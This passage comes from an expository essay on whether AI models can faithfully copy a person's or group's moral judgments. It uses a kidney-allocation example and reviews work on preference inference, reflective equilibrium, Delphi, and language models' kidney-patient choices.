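| 7 (invented) | −3 | +10 | 0 | −5 | +11 | Ruth B, copy A |

The copy matches Ruth's choices in all six repeated comparisons but gives the seventh kidney to a patient she would not choose. Ruth thinks a dependent is worth five years of life, but the copy's weights value one at only a year and a half.

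The six answers hardly restrict this exchange rate. If all three features count in a patient's favour, the answers show only that Ruth values a dependent at more than one year of life and more than two years of waiting. Rates of 1.5 and 500 life years per dependent both fit. Her seventh answer raises the minimum to about 3.3. More comparisons would narrow the range, but no finite number would reduce it to a single rate. Two sets of weights with different rates in that range will rank some possible pair of patients differently, as long as the features can vary finely enough.

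This calculation also assumes that Ruth adds up points. If she might use thresholds or exceptions instead, as many real participants do, even more rules match every tested answer but differ on untested questions.

Comparing probabilities would expose this copy sooner. Like Noothigattu and colleagues, Keswani and colleagues assume that choices are noisy. In their version, the Bradley–Terry model,

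$$\ln \frac{P(\text{choose A})}{P(\text{choose B})} = \sum_F \beta_F\,(A_F - B_F).$$

Here $\beta_F$ is the weight of feature $F$, and $A_F$ and $B_F$ are the two patients' values for it. If every five points in the table add one unit to the right-hand side, Ruth and the copy both usually pick B in comparison 1, but Ruth does so about 90% of the time and the copy only about 60%. Three suitable comparisons would be enough to calculate all three weights if the probabilities were known exactly.

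Ruth's exact probabilities are hard to measure. To estimate a probability near 80% to within five percentage points, researchers would need roughly 250 answers from her to the same question, and she would start remembering the question long before that. The calculation also depends on having the right model of her noise. Matching her probabilities isn't always desirable either. A copy that always gives Ruth's likelier answer fails this criterion because it is more consistent than she is.

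Even if we know the exact probability of each choice, we cannot tell which of two features a person values if the features always occur together. Suppose that in every tested pair, each extra dependent comes with ten extra hours of work a week. A person who gives 5 points per dependent and none for work will make the same choices, with the same probabilities, as someone who gives half a point per hour of work and none for dependents. Except in the repeated comparisons and attention checks, Keswani and colleagues drew each feature independently at random, which breaks such links. A copy trained on a hospital's past decisions would not have this advantage, because real patients' features are not drawn independently.

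### Reasons, new facts and reflection

Ruth might not be able to give precise weights if asked. In their earlier interviews, Keswani and colleagues showed participants descriptions of five strategies, such as going with their gut or using if-then rules. Many said assigning weights to features came closest to what they did, but when interviewers followed up, they could give only relative weights, not precise ones.

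In the larger study, people who completed all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. The gap between these ratings and the weights fitted to their choices was largest among people whose repeated answers were most stable. These people seemed to use few features but reported that more mattered. The differences between groups were only borderline significant, and there was no clear difference when participants ranked the features or described their strategy in words. Still, if Ruth says that a patient's drinking matters but her choices show no sign of it, "same weights" could mean either the weights she reports or the weights fitted to her choices.

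Two reasoners can also give a factor the same weight for different reasons. Ruth might give priority to patients who have waited longer because she sees the list as a queue and thinks jumping it is unfair. Her copy might do so because it treats a long wait as a sign that the patient's health is getting worse. They agree until a new treatment keeps waiting patients healthy. Ruth then still has a reason to give priority to longer waits, but her copy doesn't. Testing whether they respond alike to new facts would reveal this difference, while testing them on more pairs of the original kind would not.

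Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result about inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour, usually over a sequence of actions that change the agent's situation. If people choose better actions more often but make random errors, as is commonly assumed, their behaviour reveals their goals well enough to guide action in the original environment. But if actions start to have different consequences, pursuing the learned goals can lead to bad outcomes.

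Skalse and Abate also show that a slight mistake about how heavily a person discounts the future can lead to a very large error in the inferred goals. These worst-case results show that a large error is possible, but not that it is likely. Discounting matters little for a single survey question about two patients, but it would matter for a copy that decides whether to use a kidney today or hold it for a better match tomorrow.

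The criterion of reflection can override all the others. Suppose Ruth consistently chooses against obese patients. When somebody points this out, she is embarrassed and says a patient's body weight should matter only for its effect on the transplant. A copy that reproduces her original answers, probabilities and weights reproduces something she rejects. None of the other tests would have revealed the problem if she had kept quiet about her embarrassment.

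### The same spread or the same decision

For a group, the user also has to choose between matching the spread of opinion and matching the majority decision. Imagine that 52 of 100 volunteers would give a kidney to patient A and 48 would give it to patient B. A set of copies that splits 49 to 51 reproduces the spread of opinion almost exactly, but its majority vote gives the kidney to B. Another set splits 95 to 5, which gives the kidney to A, as the volunteers would, but makes them look nearly unanimous. Which set is better depends on whether the user wants to know how opinion is divided or what the group would decide.

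A group's decision depends on its members' views and on how it combines them. If 52 of 100 members slightly prefer A and the other 48 strongly prefer B, a majority vote favours A, but adding up the strength of everyone's preferences favours B. Even perfect copies of all 100 members may not determine what the group would decide, so a copy of the group's decisions also has to include its procedure for combining views.

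### Why behaviour does not reveal goals

So far, we have assumed that Ruth's choices express her values. Some of them are presumably mistakes, and a copy meant to reproduce her values without her mistakes has to tell the two apart. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that we cannot do this from behaviour alone, however much of it we observe.

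They describe a person with two components. A *reward function* gives a value to every action in every situation, and represents what she wants. A *planner* turns those values into actions, and includes all her skill, biases and bad habits. Her behaviour is what results from applying the planner to the reward function:

$$p(R) = \pi,$$

where $p$ is the planner, $R$ the reward function and $\pi$ her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation. The task is to work backwards from $\pi$ to $p$ and $R$.

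Any reward function will fit Ruth's behaviour. We can give her any goal, such as wasting as many kidneys as possible, and pair it with a planner that ignores the goal and always produces what she actually does. This proof is trivial, but it means that her behaviour places no limit on what she might want unless we assume something about how she pursues it.

Three simple accounts show the range of possibilities. Suppose Ruth gives the kidney to B:

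| Account of Ruth | Value of choosing A | Value of choosing B | How she chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with some goals | 0 | 1 | Takes the highest value | B |
| Perversely irrational, with the opposite goals | 0 | −1 | Takes the lowest value | B |
| No goals, only fixed habits | 0 | 0 | Follows the habit | B |

The same construction works for every choice she could ever make, so no further observation can show which of the three accounts is right. But an AI system that acts on her behalf and competently pursues her goals would give the kidney to B if the rational account is right, and to A if the perverse account is right. If she has no goals, it makes no difference what the system does.

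Armstrong and Mindermann also draw on an earlier theorem about how much *regret* this ignorance can lead to. Regret is the gap between the best achievable outcome and the actual outcome. Whatever policy the AI system follows, its regret is at least half the largest possible regret under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

Scientists usually deal with theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. The argument that this does not help has four steps:

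1. Anyone with a planner and a reward function that fit can generate Ruth's behaviour by applying one to the other, which takes very little extra code. So no account that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for her behaviour.
2. Each of the accounts in the table needs only a few lines on top of that program. For example, the rational account's reward function is "1 for doing what Ruth does, 0 for anything else." All three are therefore close to the minimum length.
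3. Now take the sensible account of Ruth, with her real goals and her real biases. Reverse the reward function, and reverse the planner so that it pursues the opposite of whatever goals it receives. The two reversals cancel out and the behaviour stays the same. This account of an anti-Ruth is only a few symbols longer, so simplicity cannot reliably distinguish her goals from their exact opposite.
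4. The sensible account is probably longer than the accounts in the table, because it has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how bad each one is.

The last step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to infer goals from behaviour. The conjecture may be wrong, because a long description can still be the shortest one available. If Ruth's brain really contains something like goals and an imperfect method of pursuing them, the shortest program for her behaviour might contain them too. Even then, the reversed account would remain a problem, since a different choice of programming language could erase a difference of a few symbols.

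The difficulty also arises outside computer science. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* that almost every theory of approximately rational agents has a rival that divides the agent into different parts, and that no evidence can distinguish the two theories.

### How people get around the problem

People infer each other's goals all the time, and they often agree on what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs, not drawn from observation alone, about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. The essay *Normative assumptions* gives regret as an example. When Ruth says "I shouldn't have done that," we take it as evidence that her choice went against what she wanted, but we could also treat her words as more behaviour to explain.

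We rarely notice these assumptions until someone leaves one out. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* imagines a man who drinks coffee every day but would rather not. A helpful AI system should treat the coffee as a lapse. But the same reasoning would let it treat his never having tried heroin as a lapse, since he would probably act as if he wanted heroin once he had tried it. His current behaviour doesn't rule out this interpretation, and most of us reject it because we already have a view about which of his desires count.

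Some assumptions are easy to build into software. In an interview with Filan (2020), Rohin Shah described experiments in which he and his colleagues simulated biased decision-makers in small grid worlds and trained a neural network to infer their goals and planning habits together. With no further assumptions, pursuing the inferred goals earned about zero reward on average, no better than pursuing random ones. To fix this, the researchers either started the network off with a nearly optimal planner or told it the true goals in half of the tasks so that it could learn the biases from those. Shah recalls that starting with the nearly optimal planner worked reasonably well.

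However, Shah points out that a model which assumes people are nearly rational and make only random errors will treat their systematic mistakes as things they wanted. If Ruth tends to pick the patient on the left when she is tired, such a model may count being on the left as something she values.

Evidence about *how* a person decides can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game in which Alice has a very strong hand, Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from her cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have decided from his confidence that she will probably lose. She makes the same move either way, but someone who could see whether her reasoning started from the cards or from Bob's behaviour could tell which goal she had.

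Such an inspection might be simple for a computer program. The essay *normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a short procedure that searches an agent's code for one part that scores outcomes and another that uses the scores to choose actions. If it finds both, it reports the scores as the agent's goals, however complicated they are. It would find nothing in a human brain, which isn't neatly divided into such parts. Researchers can ask Ruth to think aloud, or they can record which features she looks at, but they still need assumptions to interpret the results.

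People also disagree, more fundamentally, about whether a right answer exists at all. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* argues that preferences are an interpretation people place on one another, and that this interpretation feels like a fact because evolution gave everybody similar machinery for empathy. A commenter, Veedrac, objects that people really do like some things more than others. The choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is arbitrary, but that doesn't make temperature subjective. Similarly, Ruth could have real preferences even though they can be described mathematically in many ways.

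Whether a copy needs to separate Ruth's goals from her mistakes depends on what the copy is for. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof assumes that the observer can already predict behaviour perfectly, so it sets no limit on how well a copy can predict Ruth's answers. Skalse and Abate similarly note that, for imitation, the inferred goals can be wrong as long as they help to reproduce the behaviour. A copy can answer survey questions, or choose between patients of a familiar kind, without separating her goals from her mistakes, but it has to separate them if its job is to correct her mistakes or to pursue her goals by means she has never used.

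### When Monday's answer contradicts Friday's

On Monday Ruth gives the kidney to patient A. On Friday she sees the same pair and gives it to patient B, although she has learned nothing new. People in the kidney studies reversed their choices like this quite often on hard comparisons. How a researcher should respond depends on what the researcher thinks a value is.

On one view, Ruth has a stable value and her answers are noisy measurements of it, so neither day's answer has priority. The researcher should ask again in later sessions, preferably with the details shuffled, and compare the copy with her usual answer or with weights fitted to all her choices. If Ruth picks A on eight days out of ten, the copy should pick A, and its disagreement with her on the other two days isn't a flaw.

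A second view is that Ruth had no preference about this pair until somebody asked, and constructed one on the spot. The classic evidence for this comes from the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who in the early 1970s offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a modest prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Many people preferred the safer bet when they had to choose, but put a higher price on the riskier one. Choosing seems to draw attention to the chance of winning, while pricing draws attention to the size of the prize. It is hard to say which bet these people really preferred. The philosopher Brian Kim argues that this kind of evidence undermines the traditional demand that all of a person's beliefs and desires fit together. He starts instead from the more modest requirement that they be coherent relative to a particular goal.

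If Ruth constructs her answers, A on Monday and B on Friday may both be correct reports of what she preferred under each day's conditions. The researcher should record those conditions, including the wording and the preceding questions, and check whether the copy picks A under Monday's conditions and B under Friday's. If no recorded condition explains her switch, there may be no right answer for the copy to reproduce.

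Construction can also continue over time. Suppose that Ruth, like some participants in the kidney study, relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Friday's answer should count for more than Monday's if she was learning what mattered to her, but Monday's is the better guide if she was only getting tired.

The political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Answers given four years apart were about as closely related as answers given two years apart, which points to noise rather than gradual change. Converse proposed that many people had no real opinion on the more obscure questions and answered more or less at random. He called these answers *non-attitudes*.

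Vague questions could produce much the same pattern among people with steady opinions, and a single retest cannot separate the explanations. If 60 out of 100 people have a fixed opinion on a yes-or-no question and the other 40 toss a coin, an average of 80% will give the same answer both times. Agreement also averages 80% if everyone has a leaning and follows it about 89% of the time. After six sessions, we would expect 12 or 13 people to have answered yes exactly three times in the first case, but only two in the second.

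If Ruth is answering at random, a copy cannot predict her answers, and its errors are not evidence about its quality. The researcher should let her answer "no opinion" and give the copy the same option. A good copy would recognise that she has no view on the items where she chooses it.

### Reflection as the standard

The remaining view is that the target is the judgment Ruth would reach if she thought the matter through, rather than her answer on Monday or Friday. The best-known version of this view is *reflective equilibrium*, which the philosopher John Rawls made famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and Norman Daniels developed further. A person starts with her considered judgments about particular cases, the principles she thinks explain them, and her broader reasons for accepting those principles. Where these conflict, she revises whichever seems least secure until they all fit together.

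Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong explain why contradictory answers are a problem for this method. Two incompatible judgments about the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct. A person who makes both disagrees with herself, much as two equally competent people might disagree with each other. She can't reach equilibrium while she holds both, and there is usually no independent way to tell which one to trust.

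A researcher who takes this view should show Ruth her two answers and ask her to resolve the conflict. Suppose she realises that she was thinking about dependents on Monday and waiting time on Friday, and decides that dependents matter more. Her revised judgment replaces both answers, and she may want to reconsider other pairs. The copy should match the revised set, even if it then matches fewer of her original answers.

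This standard is attractive because people sometimes regret their first answers, but it is hard to use for measurement. Nobody ever finishes reflecting, so researchers have no completed set of judgments to compare with the copy. Without one, a developer can explain away any disagreement. If the copy picks A when Ruth picks B, the developer can say that she would pick A too if she thought harder. The claim that a copy matches her ideal judgment is therefore untestable unless somebody specifies in advance what reflection involves and what would count against the copy.

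Reflection may also lead to more than one result. Armstrong and Mindermann describe reflective equilibrium as underdefined and disputed, and cite evidence that people's views of their own values and rationality depend on how someone raises the subject. In a 1974 experiment, Slovic and Amos Tversky argued with participants about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about risk, and some changed their minds. The order of questions can also change how people assess their own values. If Ruth hears the case for dependents first, she may settle on different principles than if she hears the case for waiting time first. Both sets could be coherent, so we could not tell from coherence alone which is hers.

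Economists have run into a similar problem when they treat choices that violate the usual assumptions of rationality as errors and try to recover the preferences beneath them. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises this approach, which works only if a consistent set of preferences exists underneath. If Ruth constructs her preferences when asked, there may be nothing to recover, and the researcher's own ideas about rationality will determine the result.

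A more modest version of the standard is testable. Researchers could give Ruth time, relevant facts, arguments on both sides and a list of her own contradictions, then compare the copy with her revised answers. They could also check whether she still endorses those answers weeks later. If they randomly varied the order of the arguments across many people, they could see whether different orders tend to lead to the same conclusions. They could not do this with Ruth alone, because once she has heard the arguments in one order, she can't hear them for the first time in another.

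## Predicting moral judgments the system has not seen

Most tests do not define what a value is. Researchers collect people's moral judgments on a set of cases, build a system from some of those judgments, and count how many of the held-out judgments it predicts.

The meaning of the score depends on whose judgments the copy learned from. If a woman judges 40 cases and her copy learns from 20 of them, its score on the other 20 measures how well it extends her judgments to new cases. If the copy instead learns from the judgments of thousands of strangers and predicts their usual verdict, its score measures how well it models that population, and it may contain no information about her.

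### Delphi and the pooled verdict

Delphi, a language model that judges everyday situations, was an early large-scale attempt to predict a population's moral judgments about situations the model had not seen. Its developers released it in 2021, and *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of it. Delphi answers "it's good" to "helping a friend" and "it's bad" to "helping a friend spread fake news".

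Delphi's developers started with a Google language model that already had extra training on common-sense questions, and trained it further on 1.7 million examples of moral judgments from four existing datasets. Crowdworkers had supplied the judgments, and according to the original preprint, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the developers kept them as they were. The examples contain fewer than 1.7 million separate human judgments, because the developers also made new examples out of old ones. For instance, they turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and trained Delphi to disagree with the second statement.

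On held-out examples, Delphi scored 92.8%. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 79.5% without any special training, and the older GPT-3 scored 60.2%, or 82.8% with some examples in its prompt. For each of 1,000 test examples, three human raters judged whether the answer was *plausible*, and the majority decided. This scoring seems to have been fairly lenient, since two opposite verdicts on a contested case could both be plausible.

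Many of the test items were probably easy. Delphi scored 86.9% on an automatic version of the test after training on only 0.1% of the data, fewer than 2,000 examples. Training on all the data raised its score to 93.2%. A harder test used 259 situations in which added details changed how acceptable an act was. Delphi's verdicts always moved in the same direction as people's, but they matched only 74.5% of the time when the size of the change also counted.

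Delphi learned from the judgments of crowdworkers, whom Jiang and colleagues describe as mainly educated, white Americans, and its answers reflect this. For example, it says that eating with the left hand is normal in India, where many people consider it unclean. Different workers also judged different situations, so perhaps no single worker would agree with all the judgments in the training data.

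Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that even a perfect score would only show that the model mimics the opinions the people polled held at the time. They add that an average of opinions can't replace a system of ethics, because people work out their ethics through debate and dissent. Delphi's developers say it describes judgments and does not prescribe them. Talat and colleagues reply that telling users an act is wrong is prescribing, whatever the developers intended.

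A high average can also hide serious failures. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups to produce 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them overall, but around 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the statements were reworded to say that people *should* have these rights, it rejected only 0.2%, so some of the earlier rejections may have been descriptions of how the world treats poor people.

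### When people disagree

Delphi gives one verdict on each situation, which works poorly when people are divided. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, tested whether language models reproduce the division. They took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. There were 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma. The researchers asked each of ten models for as many judgments as people had given, and measured the gap

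$$\Delta_i = \left| P_i^{\text{human}} - P_i^{\text{model}} \right|,$$

where $P_i$ is the share of judgments that called the behaviour in dilemma $i$ acceptable. If 60% of people and 90% of a model's answers call it acceptable, the gap is 0.30.

OpenAI's models, including GPT-4o mini and o1, had an average gap of about 0.25, and Anthropic's Claude models averaged 0.28 at best. Pooling the answers of several models reduced the gap to 0.22. Telling the models to answer as Reddit users of various ages and genders didn't help. The models' judgments were close to people's when nearly everybody agreed, but when opinion was almost evenly split, the gap rose to about 0.34 for OpenAI's models and 0.30 for the pool.

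The dilemmas are spread evenly across levels of consensus, from an even split to complete agreement. A predictor that always gave the majority's verdict would have a gap of 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.45 when 55% do, or about 0.25 on average. A predictor that called every behaviour acceptable half the time would also average about 0.25, but its largest gaps would be where people agree. The models' averages are therefore unimpressive. Their error grows on divisive dilemmas, but we should expect this from any system that gives nearly the same answer each time it judges the same dilemma, even if that answer always matches the majority's.

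The models' explanations also contained a narrower range of reasons. Russo and colleagues used a classifier to identify the values in each explanation and grouped them into 60 kinds. The ten most common made up 81.6% of the value mentions in the models' explanations, but only 35.2% of those in people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of mentions in the models' explanations and 5.5% in people's.

To widen the range, the researchers drew sets of values at random, in proportion to how often people cited them on a given topic, and told the models to judge by those values. The average gap fell from 0.22 to 0.08, a large improvement, but the test was not fully held out because they had estimated the proportions from the human comments in the same dataset. On the most divisive dilemmas the gap fell to 0.05, which is oddly low because, with 32 answers per dilemma, even a model whose chance of answering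 "acceptable" exactly equalled the human share would miss it by about 0.07 on average.

People and models also judged different versions of the posts. Language models have trained on a great deal of Reddit, so the researchers made memorised answers less likely by having GPT-4o mini rewrite each post and keeping only the 7.2% that it no longer identified as coming from the forum. The human verdicts are on the original posts, so some of the disagreement may come from details that the rewriting removed.

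### Which kidney patients models favour

Dilemmas with only a few features make it easier to see where models and people differ. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave language models 14 pairs of kidney patients from an earlier study of human decisions. Each description gave the patient's age, alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis, and number of dependents. The patients differed in one feature in nine pairs and in two or three features in the other five. The researchers gave each model all 14 pairs 60 times. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

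Like most people, the models generally favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. They differed from people mainly in how they treated dependents. When both patients were 32 and did not drink, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the kidney to the one with one dependent over the one with two 92% of the time. GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models favoured the patient with more dependents when nothing else differed, but their choices differed from people's when the patients also differed in age or drinking.

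A further experiment compared how the models and 289 people rank features against each other, using every pairing of eight patients who were young or old, rare or frequent drinkers, and either healthy or in remission from skin cancer. People generally put age before drinking, but they might still choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. The DeepSeek models, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with people about which way each feature counts, but each decided every case by a single feature. The DeepSeek models put youth first whatever the other features were, and Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the rare drinker.

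The models did worst on the contested pairs from the study by Boerstler and colleagues. When one patient was better in every respect, more than 90% of people usually chose the same patient, and so did the models. When each patient was better in some respects, most models often chose the patient most people rejected. They gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and working hours after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity.

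The models' answers also varied much less. Across the 14 pairs, 17.31% of human answers went against the most common human choice. Models went against their own most common choices less often, from 0.24% of the time for Llama 3.3 to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. This does not show that models are steadier than an individual, because the human figure measures disagreement among many people, while each model's figure measures how much one system's answers vary. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that many users may ask a single model the same question. Nearly all of them would then receive the same answer to a question that divides the public.

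### Indecision

If people can answer that they would toss a coin to choose between two patients, their indecision counts as a judgment that an AI copy can predict correctly or incorrectly.

When Dickerson and colleagues offered a coin flip as a third option, people chose it fairly evenly across the scenarios, but models rarely chose it. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less than people did. The researchers then replaced the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". The wording affected some models, but indecision remained rare.

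People can be undecided for different reasons. In Keswani and colleagues' interviews about kidney allocation, six of the 20 participants expressed uncertainty about their judgments, and some said more information about the patients might change their minds. Someone who lacks a fact and someone who thinks the patients have equal claims might both choose to flip a coin. With a single "undecided" option, their answers would look the same, although only the first person would change her answer after learning more.

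Fine-tuning led models to choose the coin flip more, but often for pairs where people had not. Dickerson and colleagues used decisions from 132 people, who each judged 40 randomly generated pairs. They trained four small open models on everyone's first 30 decisions, 3,960 in all, and tested them on the last 10. With only two options, accuracy rose from 54–58% to 69–77%. With the coin flip available, it rose from 41–46% to 56–66%. The models' preferences about drinking and dependents also moved closer to people's.

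Before the training, the four models never chose the coin. Afterwards they chose it often, but more than 60% of their coin flips were on decisions where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the decisions where the person had flipped. This could still be better than chance. If people flipped a coin on a fifth of their decisions, a model that placed its flips at random would misplace around 80% of them. But a copy can have a realistic overall rate of indecision without predicting which cases people find hard.

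### Learning from one person's decisions

The fine-tuned models learned from everyone's pooled decisions, and their input described the patients but not the person deciding. When two people would choose differently between the same patients, such a model makes the same prediction for both. Dickerson and colleagues therefore ran a separate test of whether models can learn an individual's judgments from examples.

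The test used the same 132 people. The researchers put 20 of each person's earlier decisions in a language model's prompt and asked the model to predict the other 20 as if it were that person. They also recorded how well the model did without the examples. For comparison, they fitted a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and a small neural network to each person's same 20 decisions. The table orders the language models by how much the examples helped when there were two options.

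| Predictor | Two options, no examples | Two options, 20 examples | With coin flip, no examples | With coin flip, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% | 47.2% | 54.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.2% | 58.0% | 44.5% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.3% | 57.5% | 45.9% | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9% | 61.0% | 46.6% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2% | 64.1% | 51.6% | 54.5% |
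| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5% | 51.0% | 40.6% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% | 47.5% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9% | 54.4% | 48.2% | 43.3% |
| Decision tree | – | 76.6% | – | 71.1% |
| Small neural network | – | 82.4% | – | 76.1% |

With two options, the examples raised accuracy for four of the eight language models and lowered it for the other four. The average went from 58.6% to 58.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained nearly six points, too large a change to attribute to chance with 2,640 predictions, but it still scored 18 points below the small network.

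The network's 82.44% accuracy shows that 20 decisions contain enough information to predict most of a person's other choices in this setting. The language models had the same information but made little use of it. This may be because training adjusted the network's weights to fit each person's choices, while the language models had to infer the person's priorities from a list of past cases. The network's task was also easier in one respect, because it could only compare patients on three features.

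Only part of the network's accuracy comes from training on the individual's own decisions. The same kind of network, trained on the pooled decisions of all 132 people, predicted 76.58% of decisions in the fine-tuning test. Personal data seems to have added about six points, though the two tests used different numbers of held-out decisions. The difference was larger when people could also choose a coin flip (76.09% with personal data against 66.56% with pooled data), perhaps because people differ greatly in how willing they are to leave a decision to chance. Personal data did not improve the decision tree's accuracy with two options, but added nearly seven points with three.

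The language models did far worse than even the pooled predictors, so their main weakness was failing to predict how this group of people usually chose, a more basic problem than failing to personalise. It is unclear whether newer models would do better. The test included none from late 2026, and the largest gain came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the more recent models tested. The test also described each person only by a list of choices between patients, which contains no explanations, unlike the interviews that Park and colleagues gave their copies.

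### Does the copy decide the way the person does?

Even an accurate copy may value something for different reasons than the person does, as Ruth's did with waiting time. The people Keswani and colleagues interviewed also differed in their reasons, with some taking a long wait as a sign of urgency, others as a measure of how long the patient had suffered, and others as a matter of fairness. Several participants counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

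People disagreed about drinking and smoking in a similar way. Some participants asked whether the patient would take care of the new kidney, while others held the patient responsible for past behaviour. Both groups might reject a heavy drinker, but they could disagree about a patient who had given up alcohol years ago.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, tried to build copies that capture some of these differences. Their model works in two stages. It converts each feature of a patient into points, using a rule that it learns from the person's choices, and then compares the two patients' totals:

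$$P(\text{choose A}) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \left[h_i(A_i) - h_i(B_i)\right]\right).$$

Here $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the patients' values for feature $i$, $h_i$ is the person's rule for turning that feature into points, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns a lead in points into a probability. If every $h_i$ is a straight line, the points add up to an ordinary weighted sum of the features. If someone cares only whether a patient has any dependents, $h_i$ for that feature jumps between zero and one dependent and is flat after that. In a more flexible version, the rule for one feature can depend on the value of another.

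The researchers derive this form from a few assumptions about choice. One is that swapping the patients' positions should not change who gets the kidney. Another is that knowing how A compares with B, and B with C, is enough to work out how A compares with C. People sometimes violate both assumptions, and the researchers present them partly as ideals.

Each of 55 participants from the studies by Boerstler and colleagues had a separate model, trained on 70% of that person's choices and tested on the rest. In the first study, the two-stage model, a plain weighted sum and a standard model from cognitive science were all about 90% accurate on the held-out choices. In the second, the two-stage model was 90% accurate and the weighted sum 89%. Held-out accuracy therefore gives almost no reason to prefer either the two-stage model or the weighted sum, even though they describe the person's thinking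 differently.

Two models can predict a person's choices about equally well yet describe that person's values differently. For one participant, the two-stage model predicted 78% of the held-out choices and a weighted sum predicted 76%. According to the two-stage model, this participant cared a lot about whether a patient had any dependents but little about how many, and considered the years of life gained only when the patient had no dependents. The weighted sum treated each extra dependent as equally important and left out the link between dependents and years of life.

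We can't be sure that the more detailed description of a real participant is the right one, so Cousins and colleagues also simulated people whose rules they knew. One simulated person gave a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to each patient with dependents and a point to each patient who had waited more than six years, with some random variation. The two-stage model recovered the jumps at one dependent and at six years, and predicted 76% of held-out choices. The weighted sum missed both jumps but still predicted 74%, so finding the right rule improved accuracy by only two percentage points.

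### How the choice of dilemmas limits the test

The weighted sum can do this well because different rules often agree on the pairs tested, as Ruth's and her copy's did. For example, in nine of the 14 kidney pairs used by Dickerson and colleagues, the patients differ in only one feature. In another, neither patient drinks, and one is younger and has more dependents. Any copy that favours youth, sobriety and dependents will make the same choice in all ten, however it ranks the three. Only the other four pairs test how it trades one feature against another.

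The models' scores on different sets of pairs fit this explanation. The models mostly agreed with the majority when only age or drinking differed, but given randomly generated pairs and no examples, they correctly predicted only 54% to 64% of individual decisions. Random pairs contain more conflicts between features, and individuals also differ in how they judge them.

It isn't clear what a representative set of everyday moral dilemmas would look like, because there is no register of moral situations to sample from, as there is for voters. Talat and colleagues raise this problem for Delphi and point out that several of the original datasets drew heavily on the same Reddit forum that Russo and colleagues used. Its users write about quarrels with relatives, partners and flatmates, so accuracy on their dilemmas is weak evidence of how a copy would judge a doctor or a soldier. Some of Delphi's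 verdicts are hardly moral. For example, it calls drinking soy milk "bad" for someone who is allergic to soy, which is health advice.

Matching held-out verdicts is therefore good evidence that a copy can predict new cases *of the kind tested*. Researchers could learn more from the same number of questions by choosing cases on which rival copies disagree. For the participant who cared mainly about whether a patient had any dependents, a useful pair would be two patients who differ only in whether they have one dependent or two. The weighted sum counts the second dependent as much as the first, while the two-stage model predicts only a weak preference between the patients. Because answers to close comparisons are noisy, researchers would need several such pairs.

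## Simulating particular people's survey answers

Dickerson and colleagues gave language models no information about a person except 20 choices between kidney patients. Survey researchers have built copies of people from far more information, including life stories and hundreds of questionnaire answers. Two large projects had very different results. Park and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, report that their copies match people's survey answers almost as often as people repeat their own answers when asked again. Peng and colleagues, mostly at Columbia, report that their copies are hardly more accurate than a language model with no information about anyone.

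### The interviews and the five personas

Park and colleagues recruited US adults from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. In June and early July 2024, each participant talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer. The interviewer read questions from a script by the American Voices Project, an interview study of American life, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide when to ask a follow-up. The researchers used an existing script so that they could not tailor the questions to their own tests. The script begins by asking for the participant's life story, covers work, money, health, the police, race, religion and politics, and ends with "What do you value the most in your life?" Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average.

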